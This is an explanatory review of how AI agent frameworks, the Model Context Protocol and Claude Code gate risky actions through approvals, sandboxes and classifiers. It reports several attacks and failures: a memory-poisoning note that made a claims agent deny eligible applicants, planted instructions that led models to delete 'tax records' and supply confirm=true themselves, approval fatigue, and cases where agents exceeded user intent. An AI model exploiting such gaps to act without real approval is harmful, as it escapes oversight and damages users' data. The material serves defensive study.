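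These patterns vary with the task. Of the 52 turns in which GPT-4o changed the database, 9 contained two or more changes, while Claude never made more than one per turn. On five tasks that naturally consist of two independent actions, such as deploying a release and notifying the team, GPT-4o issued both in a single turn in all 500 runs. Batching two consequential actions is more worrying because if the developer has gated only one, the other takes effect during the pause. In τ-bench, the reference solutions for 45 of the 115 retail tasks contain at least two changes. GPT-4o dates from 2024, however, and newer models may batch actions more or less often.

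An attacker can also get a model to produce this plan. Khan hid a refund instruction in a support ticket, and GPT-4o then combined the refund with lookups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini in none. In all 121 runs that combined them, the refund went through during the pause in the test graph.

There is less evidence from real users. Khan found 13 public reports of related failures in the issue trackers of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six concern repeated actions, two concern cancellation and five concern several approvals pending at once. None describes an action that ran while someone was still deciding whether to approve it. Users may well not notice when this happens, or may blame the tool, but for now the evidence for the leak comes from experiments.

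### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair is SoundGate, a small separate program that has to admit every consequential action before it happens. The developer routes each tool through a wrapper of about 22 lines of Python. The wrapper sends SoundGate the identity of the run, a key that names the action, such as "refund:order-123", and a flag for whether the action needs approval. It performs the action only if the answer is "release". SoundGate goes through its checks in a fixed order:

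1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If this run has already had a release for this key, refuse the duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected this action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

When LangGraph restarts a node and submits the refund again, SoundGate rejects the second submission, so the customer gets $400. It also rejects submissions from a worker thread that keeps running after a cancellation. With SoundGate in place, Khan's tests showed no remaining violations on any of the six frameworks, and no action leaked when he repeated the 1,200 live runs.

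These checks do not cover whether the run is paused, so in the refund example SoundGate lets the email go out while the supervisor considers the refund, unless the developer has also flagged the email as needing approval. For the approval pause alone, a developer might do almost as well by requiring approval for the email tool inside the framework, although LangGraph has had bugs with several pending approvals. SoundGate helps more with repeated and late actions, for which developers have no equivalent flag to set.

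Khan argues that some component of this kind is needed. Suppose the branches of a step run concurrently and an approval gate suspends only its own branch. An action on another branch can then take irreversible effect before anyone has decided, unless something delays it. If the framework's own schedule delays it, every such action must wait for the gate, and the framework loses the parallelism it was designed for. The alternative is a component outside the schedule that decides whether each action may proceed. That component could be part of the framework, but Khan puts it outside so that an operator can install it once for several frameworks without waiting for each of them to change.

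Khan used three different tools to prove that a model of SoundGate's decision logic never releases a rejected action, the same action twice, anything from a cancelled run, or a gated action before approval. One of the tools, a model checker, covered all 74.8 million possible states with four runs and three keys. Another proof holds for any number of runs and keys. These proofs apply to the model, not the running program, so Khan compared the two on 12 million random operations and found no difference. By the usual rule of thumb, zero failures in n trials puts the failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which here is one in four million for that mix of operations. A further tool explored every possible interleaving of two threads in the real code.

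The work also found two errors in SoundGate. In an early version, if someone resubmitted a held action with the approval flag off, SoundGate released the action but kept the old hold, so a later approval released it again. Randomised tests exposed that bug, and model checking exposed the other, in which SoundGate recorded a late rejection for an action it had already released. Two such errors in a program of this size suggest that the proofs were worth the effort.

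On 20 τ-bench episodes lasting 30 to 40 seconds, the gate added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each change and refused none of the 20 legitimate changes. Approval in that test was immediate. Keeping a record on disk that survives a crash raises the delay to roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds, still far less than the time a person takes to decide.

SoundGate also has less obvious drawbacks. When it is down, the wrapper refuses every action, which is appropriate for refunds but irritating for everything else. If the tool crashes after SoundGate releases a refund but before the payment goes out, a retry under the same key counts as a duplicate and the refund never happens. "At most once" allows this, and a missed refund is probably better than a duplicate one because the customer will complain about it. An action released just before a cancellation can still take effect just after it. The gate also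 doesn't help when a supervisor approves an action without reading it.

All of these guarantees assume complete mediation, so any tool that a developer forgets to wrap runs without approval. Khan acknowledges this, and a table of ways to secure the assumption lists "convention" as what enforces the wrapper. Khan also supplies a scanner that can find direct calls to known tools in the source code, but it misses calls that a program constructs while running.

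The stronger option uses the operating system. Khan ran the tools in a Linux network environment that could reach only SoundGate. An unwrapped tool that tried to connect elsewhere got a network error, so a forgotten wrapper showed up as a broken feature the first time anyone used it. Writing to shared files needs separate restrictions, which Khan also tested. A confined tool cannot contact a payment company itself, so a real deployment would also need a component beyond SoundGate to carry out the actions it releases. Finding every consequential tool in a large codebase is likely to take far longer than writing the 22 lines of code.

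### Temporal

A natural reaction to the table is to move the agent to an engine built for reliable workflows, and Temporal is the usual suggestion. It records the result of every completed step, called an *activity*, and after a crash replays the record instead of repeating the work. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* shows an agent that proposes an action, waits for a person's message if the action is risky, and then executes or cancels it.

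Khan ran the same four tests on Temporal. An action that had completed before the approval request happened exactly once, even after Khan shut down the worker and made a new one replay the whole history. The other results were much like those of the agent frameworks. A parallel activity took effect while the workflow waited for approval, and an activity that overran its time limit took effect after the timeout. Cancellation worked for activities that regularly reported back to Temporal, which is how they receive a cancellation. It failed for a blocking activity that did not report back.

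Temporal's documentation describes its cancellation and timeouts as cooperative and never suggests that a pause in one branch stops the others, so Khan does not count the parallel activity as a broken promise. For someone choosing software, Temporal solves the $800 refund problem but does not prevent the premature email. The SoundGate wrapper held the parallel action in Temporal too, without changes to the gate.

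### Later fixes, and protections that start switched off

Khan's results are a snapshot of particular releases, and only LangGraph was checked in two versions.

 

According to Khan, LangGraph's maintainers merged a partial fix for single interrupts, closed three bugs in the routing of parallel interrupts in January 2026, and have an open issue for the general case, in which a node with two pending interrupts runs again after only one answer. That issue concerns misdirected approvals, so resolving it would not necessarily stop an ungated action. Khan also reported a fault in how LangGraph saves its progress that made one machine, but not another, repeat an action after a crash. Several developers reproduced the fault, and three proposed code changes would correct the order in which LangGraph writes its records. LangChain's current documentation covers features from version 1.2.12, which is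 newer than the release Khan tested, and still describes the restart on resume as normal behaviour.

The same documentation now advises teams that handle approvals in another system to have one node submit the job and save its identifier. After the pause, the workflow should check the job's status in that system instead of treating resumption as approval. This resembles Khan's design, except that each team has to build it. OpenAI similarly advises developers to put checks next to the tool that acts, because its input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and its output checks run only for the agent that gives the final answer.

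Khan tested functions that a developer had switched on, while *The Containment Gap* (Hossain, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) examined what protection exists if the developer does nothing. It assessed LangChain's agents, OpenAI's Agents SDK and AutoGPT, an early framework for autonomous agents, against six principles. These included a policy check between the model's plan and its execution, limits on each session's tools, and validation of what an agent writes to its long-term memory. None of the three frameworks applied any of the principles by default. OpenAI's SDK offered five of the six as options, LangChain four and AutoGPT one.

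The audit is coarser than Khan's tests because it records whether a mechanism exists, not whether it works. OpenAI's optional checks therefore get partial credit without a test of what happens to a parallel tool call. The audit also marks OpenAI's SDK down for not validating memory, although the SDK has no memory layer of its own. Still, the two studies complement each other. A developer has to know that a protection exists and turn it on, and even then it may cover less than its name suggests.

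Hossain and colleagues also attacked a LangChain agent that decided simulated welfare claims. At the eleventh of 40 claims, they added a false policy note to its memory with instructions to deny poorer applicants from one region. The agent then denied every later claim from eligible applicants in that region, whether it ran on a small open model, GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 4.5. Under a more complicated eligibility rule, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still decided 92.5% of all claims correctly after the attack, but its wrongful denial rate in the targeted region rose from zero to 75%. Someone monitoring only overall accuracy could easily miss that increase.

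A filter on memory writes stopped the attack in most configurations, and a list of permitted tools and file paths blocked all 100 attempts to misuse tools, each in well under a millisecond. The memory filter looks for suspicious phrases, and Hossain and colleagues concede that an attacker could get past it by rewording the note. The list is harder to evade because it blocks any tool or path that isn't on it.

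## Consent rules and tool labels in the Model Context Protocol

A developer who builds an agent on one of the frameworks Khan tested usually knows which tools can do damage, and can gate those. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, makes this harder because it lets users add tools that strangers wrote. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, counted 18,688 distinct servers in its official registry on 27 July 2026. When a user adds one, the chance to refuse a deletion depends on two programs by different authors, and each author can assume that the other has provided that chance.

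### How a tool list and a tool call travel

The Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (November 2025 version) defines three roles. The *host* is the application the user works in, such as a coding assistant. The *client* is a connector inside the host. The *server* is a program that offers tools, on the user's machine or at a web address.

Suppose a user connects a coding assistant to a server for a customer database. The exchange goes as follows:

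1. The client sends the server a request called `tools/list`.
2. The server returns its tools. Each has a name, usually a description in plain language, and a *schema*, which specifies the arguments the tool accepts. An entry may also carry labels about the tool's behaviour.
3. The host shows the list to the model, which picks a tool and fills in the arguments.
4. The client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and those arguments.
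5. The server runs the tool and returns the result, which the host passes to the model.

No step involves a person. A host that requires approval has to add it between steps 3 and 4, and the `tools/call` request has no standard field for the outcome. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang et al., 2026) points out that the server cannot detect whether the host asked anyone.

### What the format enforces and what the specification asks for

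MCP messages follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a general format for calling functions in another program. A server answers a malformed request or an unknown tool name with an error. Programmers follow rules like these because a program that breaks them usually stops working. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 locally run servers at random in August 2026 and got 195 to start. Those 195 offered 2,766 tools, none of which had a fatal fault in its schema.

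The consent rules in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are conventions, and each host's developers decide whether to enforce them. The tools page of the November 2025 specification states that "there SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny tool calls. The overview of the same version sounds stricter, stating that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But the specification treats such words as formal requirements only when they appear in capitals, and this "must" is in lower case. The overview also states that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". This limit is technical, because a message format can define the structure of a request but cannot establish that somebody read a dialog box.

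The newest version dates from 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) repeats the sentence about the human in the loop unchanged, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no revisions to consent or labels.

One revision does affect *elicitation*, MCP's term for a server asking the host to put a question to the user, such as "Really drop this database?" Until July, the server sent this request itself in the middle of a call. Now it answers the call with the status `input_required` and the question, and the client repeats the call with the user's reply attached. Every request also lists the features the client supports, so a server can check each time whether the host can relay a question. However, the reply is a short field such as "accept", and the server cannot tell whether a person or a program filled it in.

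### Four labels and their defaults

Since March 2025, a server has been able to attach four yes-or-no labels, called *tool annotations*, to each tool. The definitions and defaults below come from the Model Context Protocol schema, and the client behaviour comes from a March 2026 post on the protocol's blog.

| Label | Meaning if true | Value if missing | What a client might do if true |
|---|---|---|---|
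| readOnlyHint | The tool does not change its environment | False | Skip the confirmation |
| destructiveHint | The tool may destroy things and does not only add them | True | Show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | The tool may deal with outside parties, as a web search does | True | Check the output for hostile text |

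A client that follows the defaults assumes the worst about an unlabelled tool: that it may change or destroy data, have additional effects if a call is retried, and reach the outside world. The destructive and idempotent labels are meaningful only when readOnlyHint is false, so wrongly setting readOnlyHint to true makes both irrelevant.

All four labels are hints, as their names indicate. Under the specification, clients "MUST" consider labels untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but each client decides which servers to trust. According to the Model Context Protocol post, most clients trust a server once the user installs it. A user who installs a server just to try it out therefore causes these clients to trust its labels.

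### A deletion labelled read-only

Suppose the customer database server offers a tool called `run_query`, which accepts commands in the database language SQL. Its author intended it for sales reports and set `readOnlyHint` to true, but the code passes any command to the database. The host asks for approval before each tool call unless `readOnlyHint` is true. Yao and colleagues found that VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, makes this kind of exception. The user then asks the agent to tidy up duplicate customers.

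1. The client fetches the tool list, and the host records `run_query` as read-only.
2. The model wrongly treats customers without an email address as duplicates and calls `run_query` with the command `DELETE FROM customers WHERE email IS NULL`.
3. The host looks up the label, finds "true" and shows no prompt.
4. The server forwards the command, and the database deletes 4,000 customers.
5. The server reports success, with the text "4,000 rows affected".

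Every message was valid, and nobody acted in bad faith. The wrong label was worse here than no label, because without one the default of "false" would have applied and the user would have seen the command before it ran. The label was bound to be wrong for some calls, because it is fixed for the whole tool, while the tool's effect depends on the argument.

The author could split the tool into one that reads and one that writes, so that each can be labeled accurately. If the reading tool had a read-only credential, a wrong label would no longer matter in step 4.

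### What an untrusted label is worth

Before adopting the labels, MCP's maintainers argued about whether clients should use labels from untrusted servers. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what use a client could make of a label it could not trust. Basil Hosmer thought clients should ignore all labels from untrusted servers, even the display title. According to the Model Context Protocol post, they compromised by calling every label a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

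The pessimistic defaults make the objection stronger. A client that follows them already treats a tool as destructive by default, so the label "destructive" adds nothing. Only labels such as "read-only" or "not destructive" can make the client less cautious, and those are the labels a dishonest server would fake.

The post responds that some servers do deserve trust. A company that runs its own servers behind a login knows who wrote the labels and can base its approval policy on them. The post calls labels from a random server on the internet "informational at best". A policy engine (software that applies a company's rules to each call) can also combine a label with other evidence, so no single label has to be reliable.

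This seems right for vetted servers, where the more likely danger is a model that misreads its task or follows an instruction planted in a document. But vetting the company behind a server is not enough. Whoever wrote `run_query` would pass any character check, and someone would have to read the code to find the fault. The maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee.

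### Proposals for further labels

By March 2026 contributors had filed five formal proposals for new labels or close equivalents. GitHub and OpenAI jointly wrote one, covering trust and data sensitivity, after running into gaps with MCP in production. Another proposes a broad set of labels for company governance and user interfaces. The other three propose one label each: `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`. The charter of the Model Context Protocol interest group on annotations gives the total as six and includes model preferences among the subjects. The group can only recommend changes, and the July version adopted none of the proposals.

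A tool's risk depends on what else is connected. Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. A tool that searches email is fairly harmless alone, but combined with a tool that fetches web pages and one that posts to them, it gives an attacker a way to extract private email. If labels covered these three properties, a host could detect when a session has all of them and ask for approval before any data is sent out. The current labels cover them only partly, through openWorldHint.

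Jonathan Hefner, another maintainer, objected that an early draft of the governance proposal did not make clear how a client would behave differently when it received the labels. The Model Context Protocol post turns this objection into a test for every proposal and adds a second test, which is whether a label is valuable only when it is true. If so, its proposers want a contract and should put it in the authorization layer or the runtime instead. The trifecta labels do poorly on the second test when the server is dishonest, because it could deny that its tool sends data out. They would still help with honest servers, since a user can't easily see how tools from five different authors combine.

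The charter also lists as an open question whether labels should be able to change between calls. Changeable labels would help with `run_query`, which can be harmless on one call and destructive on the next.

### How many tools carry labels

Estimates from 2026 of the share of tools with labels range from under a fifth to about three quarters. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) gives the lowest estimate, having found labels on 325 of the 1,856 tools it examined. All 1,856 had a name, a description and a schema, and the paper's table of schema fields shows how much inclusion differs between required and optional fields.

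| Study and date | Sample | Tools with at least one label |
|---|---|---|
| Trofimov and Novikov, 27 July 2026 | 98,291 tools on 4,838 remote servers | 74.0%, or 52.8% without the largest publisher |
| Afsar, August 2026 | 2,766 tools on 195 local servers | 41.2% |
| *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, July 2026 | 1,856 tools | 17.5% |

The 74% is largely due to one publisher, which contributed 45% of the tools and set all four labels on each of them. Afsar's figure is probably a better guide to a typical local server, because the sample was random and nobody repaired the servers that failed to start. Afsar had found labels on 58.5% of tools in a smaller, hand-picked list of well-known servers, so surveys of popular servers overstate the share of tools with labels.

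In the random draw, 72 servers labelled every tool and 122 labelled none. Developers seem either to label their tools or never to have thought about it. The project's own examples may not have encouraged labelling. Its "Everything" server, a demonstration for developers, had labels on one of its 18 tools until May 2026, when the maintainers merged *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (olaservo, 2026), which labelled the rest.

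Destructive tools often lack the label that would identify them. Yao and colleagues examined source code from 1,000 repositories in the official registry, the 200 most popular and 800 drawn at random. They counted a tool as destructive if any call to it could irreversibly delete data, send a message, move money or run arbitrary commands. In November 2026 they estimated that 70% of destructive tools had neither a confirmation step nor a "destructive" label, and that another 20% had the label but no confirmation step. The 70% is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 43% to 88%. The estimate that 90% in total lacked a confirmation step is more precise, with an interval from 82% to 95%.

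### Whether the labels are true

No study appears to have measured how often the four labels match what tools do. Research has begun on a related question, whether tools' written descriptions match their code. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t believe everything you read*, note that MCP does not enforce this match. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that clients check tools for consistency before showing them to a model. Neither paper establishes how accurate the labels are, because a description can be accurate while the label beside it is wrong.

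The closest thing to an error rate comes from Yao and colleagues, who calculated how often destructive tools would run without approval if every host required approval for each tool unless its labels declared it read-only or non-destructive. This would happen in 5.4% of the pairings of a destructive tool with a host, because the tool carried one of those labels and the server did not request confirmation. The share rose to at least 10.6% when they added destructive tools that their search program had first missed.

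These figures are shares of all destructive tools, including unlabelled ones, so the error rate among labelled ones must be higher. However, language models decided which tools were destructive, and in a check of 60 tools they sometimes classed actions as destructive that human annotators considered reversible, such as renaming a project. The figures also do not cover harmless tools labelled destructive, or the idempotentHint and openWorldHint labels.

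### How many servers require authentication

Authentication establishes who is calling a server but doesn't show that a person agreed to the call. Still, a server without authentication can receive calls from people who never went through a host's approval step.

The available figures measure different things. Trofimov and Novikov requested tool lists from 9,234 remote addresses without logging in. Of these, 4,838 returned tools, and nearly all the others failed to connect or timed out. None of the servers that responded rejected the request for lack of a login. Some may still require a login to call a tool, which the researchers did not test. In Afsar's sample of 400 local servers, 53 (13.3%) could not start without a credential.

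Arcade's *State of MCP Tools*, a vendor's report, puts the share of servers that require credentials much higher, at 88%, though only 8.5% use OAuth, a standard that lets users grant limited access without handing over a password. This need not contradict Afsar, since a server can start and list its tools without the credentials it later needs to do any work. Forkast reports that the security company Trend Micro found 492 servers exposed to the network with no authentication or encryption, and 1,402 tools available to anyone who connected. None of these surveys gives the share of public servers that would reject a tool call from an unknown user.

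### How hosts treat the consent rule

Yao and colleagues studied 41 popular open-source hosts, the other side of the connection. Twenty-five were finished applications and 16 were software development kits (SDKs), libraries that developers use to build their own agents. An AI coding agent traced what each host does by default before an ordinary MCP tool call. A second agent, from another vendor, got the same result for all 20 hosts it rechecked.

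| Default before an ordinary tool call | Hosts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | 7 | VS Code, Gemini CLI, Zed |
| Ask unless the labels mark the tool as safe | 1 | Codex CLI |
| Let a language model judge the call | 1 | Qwen Code |
| No approval step | 32 | Cline, Goose, LibreChat, n8n, OpenAI Agents SDK |

All 16 SDKs and 16 of the 25 applications are in the last row. This is easier to defend for the SDKs, because an SDK has no screen of its own on which to ask for approval, and 12 of the 16 offer an approval option or a place to add one. Except in Codex CLI and Qwen Code, a "destructive" label made no difference in any host. Hosts that ask for approval would have asked without the label, and the rest ignore it.

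Commercial products seem to require approval more often. When Yao and colleagues added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, the share of application pairings with no approval fell from 60.7% to 47.5%. This is about the drop we would expect if all seven ask for approval, although the researchers relied on vendors' documentation for those applications. The choice of hosts may also explain why *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) described a prompt before every call as the normal default. A broader survey that Yao and colleagues cite found a blocking approval step in 37.2% of MCP client applications on GitHub.

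Hosts can also err towards caution. In *MCP Annotations Being Ignored*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, developers complain that ChatGPT asked for approval of every call and showed a "write" badge on tools they had labelled read-only. The specification recommends this caution when a client has no reason to trust the server, but it removes an author's main incentive to label tools.

To test the effect of the missing step, Yao and colleagues built a small notes server and asked agents to delete a note called "old draft". The list of notes contained a planted instruction to delete "tax records 2025" as well. Across four SDKs with default settings, four of five low-cost models carried out the planted deletion in 479 of 960 runs, and the fifth, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never did. When the server relied only on a "destructive" label, every attempted deletion succeeded. Another version required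 the argument `confirm=true`, and the models often supplied it themselves, even when the planted text had not mentioned it. Stronger models might resist the instruction more often, but a confirmation that the model can give is still only a convention.

### Each side waits for the other

A server's author can have the server ask the user for confirmation through elicitation instead of relying on the host, but few do. Of the 1,000 repositories, 36 mention elicitation, and in 19 of them a total of 168 tools request confirmation by default before a destructive action. If the host cannot relay the request, 130 of those tools can still run without a human answer. Some proceed at once, and the others accept a flag that the model can set. A server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", but most of the hosts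 in the table do not.

Yao and colleagues calculated what several changes would achieve across the 25 applications, where 60.7% of pairings currently have no approval step:

- If every host relayed elicitation to the user, the share would fall only to 56.7%, because most destructive tools never ask.
- If every destructive tool without another way to reach the user asked through elicitation and refused when it got no answer, the share would fall to zero, but the server would refuse in 71.0% of pairings.
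- If every host asked unless a tool's labels declared it safe, the share would fall to 5.4%.

The last change follows the specification's defaults and requires nothing from server authors, but it would interrupt users more often. Among tools that the search program flagged as dangerous but that turned out to be harmless, hosts would ask for approval in 82.6% of pairings instead of 32.5%, and people who see too many prompts tend to approve them without reading. Accurate labels would lower that rate, which is probably the best practical argument for writing them. A prompt also covers only its own call, as the parallel actions in Khan's tests showed.

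Under the second change, the server refuses in many cases where the user has already given approval through the host, because the server cannot see that approval. Yao and colleagues suggest letting a host declare in its messages that it obtains human approval, so that a server need refuse only when nobody was asked. The server would then have to rely on the host's declaration without being able to check it, much as the host now relies on the server's labels.

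## Permission prompts and sandboxes in Claude Code and Cowork

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, launched with the approval step that most MCP hosts lack. It could read files freely but had to ask the user before it wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Anthropic has since moved much of the protection into operating-system limits and a second model that reviews the agent's actions. *How we contain Claude across products*, which Anthropic published in May 2026, explains why and describes several failures along the way.

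The prompts suited the first users because most were developers, who can read shell commands and would probably recognise a dangerous one if they looked at it. But within weeks Anthropic saw signs of *approval fatigue*, the tendency to pay less attention to each request as the number grows.

### What a 93% approval rate shows

Anthropic's usage data showed that people approved about 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

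An approval rate this high doesn't prove inattention. If one request in 50 is bad, a user who checks every request perfectly approves 98% of them, while a user who never looks approves 100%, so the approval rate alone barely distinguishes the two. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. It also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of permission requests. That comparison is also weak evidence of inattention, because people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety.

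An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

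Fatigue explains the smaller part of the problem. Even early on, testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands, which suggests that many never read the prompts closely. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose. Developers on their own machines may well be more careful, but they would have to be several times more careful for the prompts to be a dependable barrier.

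### What developers report about their own habits

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. They recruited through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a service that supplies paid research participants. They discarded 380 of the 583 submissions, including 251 completed implausibly fast.

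The survey listed seven types of agent action, and 64% of respondents said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. Among the 105 people who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that chance could easily produce. Code review can't make up for weak review of actions, because an agent that reads a password file may leave no trace of it in the code. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

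Of the respondents who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. This may be because these developers watch the agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users similarly approved automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupted more often.

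Wu and colleagues point out that quickly approving a familiar, low-risk command is reasonable, so the 64% describes a habit rather than an error rate. They also relied on people's memories, did not ask which commands respondents had approved in advance, and did not try to recruit a representative sample.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend that tools not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since users may approve out of fatigue. Many tools treat them that way by offering a "don't ask again" button. In Claude Code, 62% of users had either clicked that button for shell commands or used a mode that skips all prompts, so one click made out of fatigue may have removed many later decisions.

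Asking people to set the rules beforehand may not help much either. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies the participants wrote blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model.

### Limits in the operating system

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) announced a sandbox for the shell commands that Claude Code runs. The user decides once what those commands can reach, and the agent then works within those limits without asking. Commands can write only to the project folder and connect only to domains the user has approved.

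Permission prompts fell by 84%. A developer who used to see 100 prompts would now see 16, and most of those would concern something outside the sandbox boundary, so each deserves more attention. The 84% measures only interruptions, not whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully or whether less went wrong.

Anthropic uses four isolation tools across its products. They differ mainly in how much of the operating system the agent's code shares with the computer it runs on. (The *kernel* is the core of an operating system, which controls access to files, memory and the network.)

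| Tool | Where Anthropic uses it | What it enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt | Claude Code on macOS | The Mac's kernel checks each file access and connection against a list of what the command may do |
| bubblewrap | Claude Code on Linux | The kernel gives the command a restricted view of the file system, and a relay sends its network traffic through a proxy |
| gVisor | Code that Claude runs on Anthropic's servers for claude.ai | A substitute kernel handles the code's requests, so the code has little direct contact with the server's real kernel |
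| Full virtual machine | Cowork | A *hypervisor*, software that simulates a separate computer, gives the code its own kernel, files and processes |

Seatbelt and bubblewrap also apply their limits to any program that a command starts. The "rm -rf" hook in the first section missed a Python script that erased the same folder. The sandbox blocks that script if the folder is outside the project, but not if it is inside.

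The default limits on reading are much looser. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing* documentation (as of May 2026), a sandboxed command can read the whole computer except certain denied directories. Under these defaults, the agent at PocketOS could probably still have found the stray token, but its call to Railway would have needed an approved domain. The documentation stresses that an effective sandbox must limit both file and network access. Without network limits, an agent can send out any key it can read, and if it can write anywhere, it can alter the system to regain network access.

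The sandbox also covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow the permission rules instead. When Claude controls the screen, it acts on the user's real desktop.

### Cowork's virtual machine

Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work. Its users often can't tell whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their judgment. The first version ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine. The user chose a folder to share, and the agent could see almost none of the computer's other files. Passwords stayed in the host computer's keychain.

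In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to apply the sandbox's limits, so a persuasive prompt injection or a careless click can cause a command to run without them. Cowork's design removed this weakness because no component inside its virtual machine had the authority to grant an exception.

However, if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working altogether. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop, the part that calls the model and handles its replies, onto the host computer and kept only code execution in the virtual machine. It considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still limits the code the agent runs.

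Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some need to work with databases or other programs on the host. This seems the more serious concession, because a local server now runs like any other program the user installs, and its safety again depends on someone's judgment about who wrote it. Administrators decide which servers to allow.

For shared folders, Cowork offers read-only access, read-write access, and read-write access without deletion. The last option enforces a no-deletion rule without a permission prompt, although an agent could presumably still replace a file's contents with something useless.

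Isolation also prevents companies from monitoring the agent as they would an ordinary program, because their security software can't inspect activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Auto mode

A sandbox needs new configuration whenever the agent needs a new capability, and many developers preferred to switch the prompts off. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced *auto mode*, which hands the approvals to a model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the steps:

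1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. So do edits inside the project folder, which the developer can inspect and undo through version control.
2. For most other actions, a classifier gives a quick yes or no. Its instructions are to block when in doubt, and in a test on 10,000 real actions it blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones.
3. If the quick check blocks an action, the model considers it again and reasons before it decides. This lowers the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%.
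4. A blocked action goes back to the agent with a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent therefore can't argue for a bad action, and hostile text on a web page never reaches the classifier directly.

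Anthropic tested the system on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The system missed about 17% of them, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The quick check alone missed only 6.6% but raised about 20 times as many false alarms. Anthropic's choice to accept more misses for fewer false alarms is probably sensible for a tool people use all day, since constant false alarms would drive them back to skipping all checks.

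In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected that the action was dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that helped more than it hurt.

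Auto mode compares well with people who click through prompts. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers. Human review would have added little, because the testers caught only six commands that auto mode let through. Anthropic also reviewed real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. That comparison is less convincing, because users chose their own mode and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

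On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most other Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice makes sense if the reviewer sees few requests and studies each one, even though testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

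The classifier catches most dangerous attempts, but at a 17% miss rate, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 84%, assuming the misses are independent.

### Where the boundaries failed

When a developer opens a project, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run before this question appeared. In the simplest case, the project contained a settings file with a hook, and Claude Code processed that file while starting up. A developer who downloaded a stranger's project only to look at it could therefore have run the stranger's code.

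The trust question worked, but the settings reached the computer by a path that bypassed it, which is a failure of complete mediation. Anthropic fixed this by leaving a project's settings unread until the user accepts the folder. Protection then depends on the user's answer, so the trust question needs at least as much attention as any other approval prompt.

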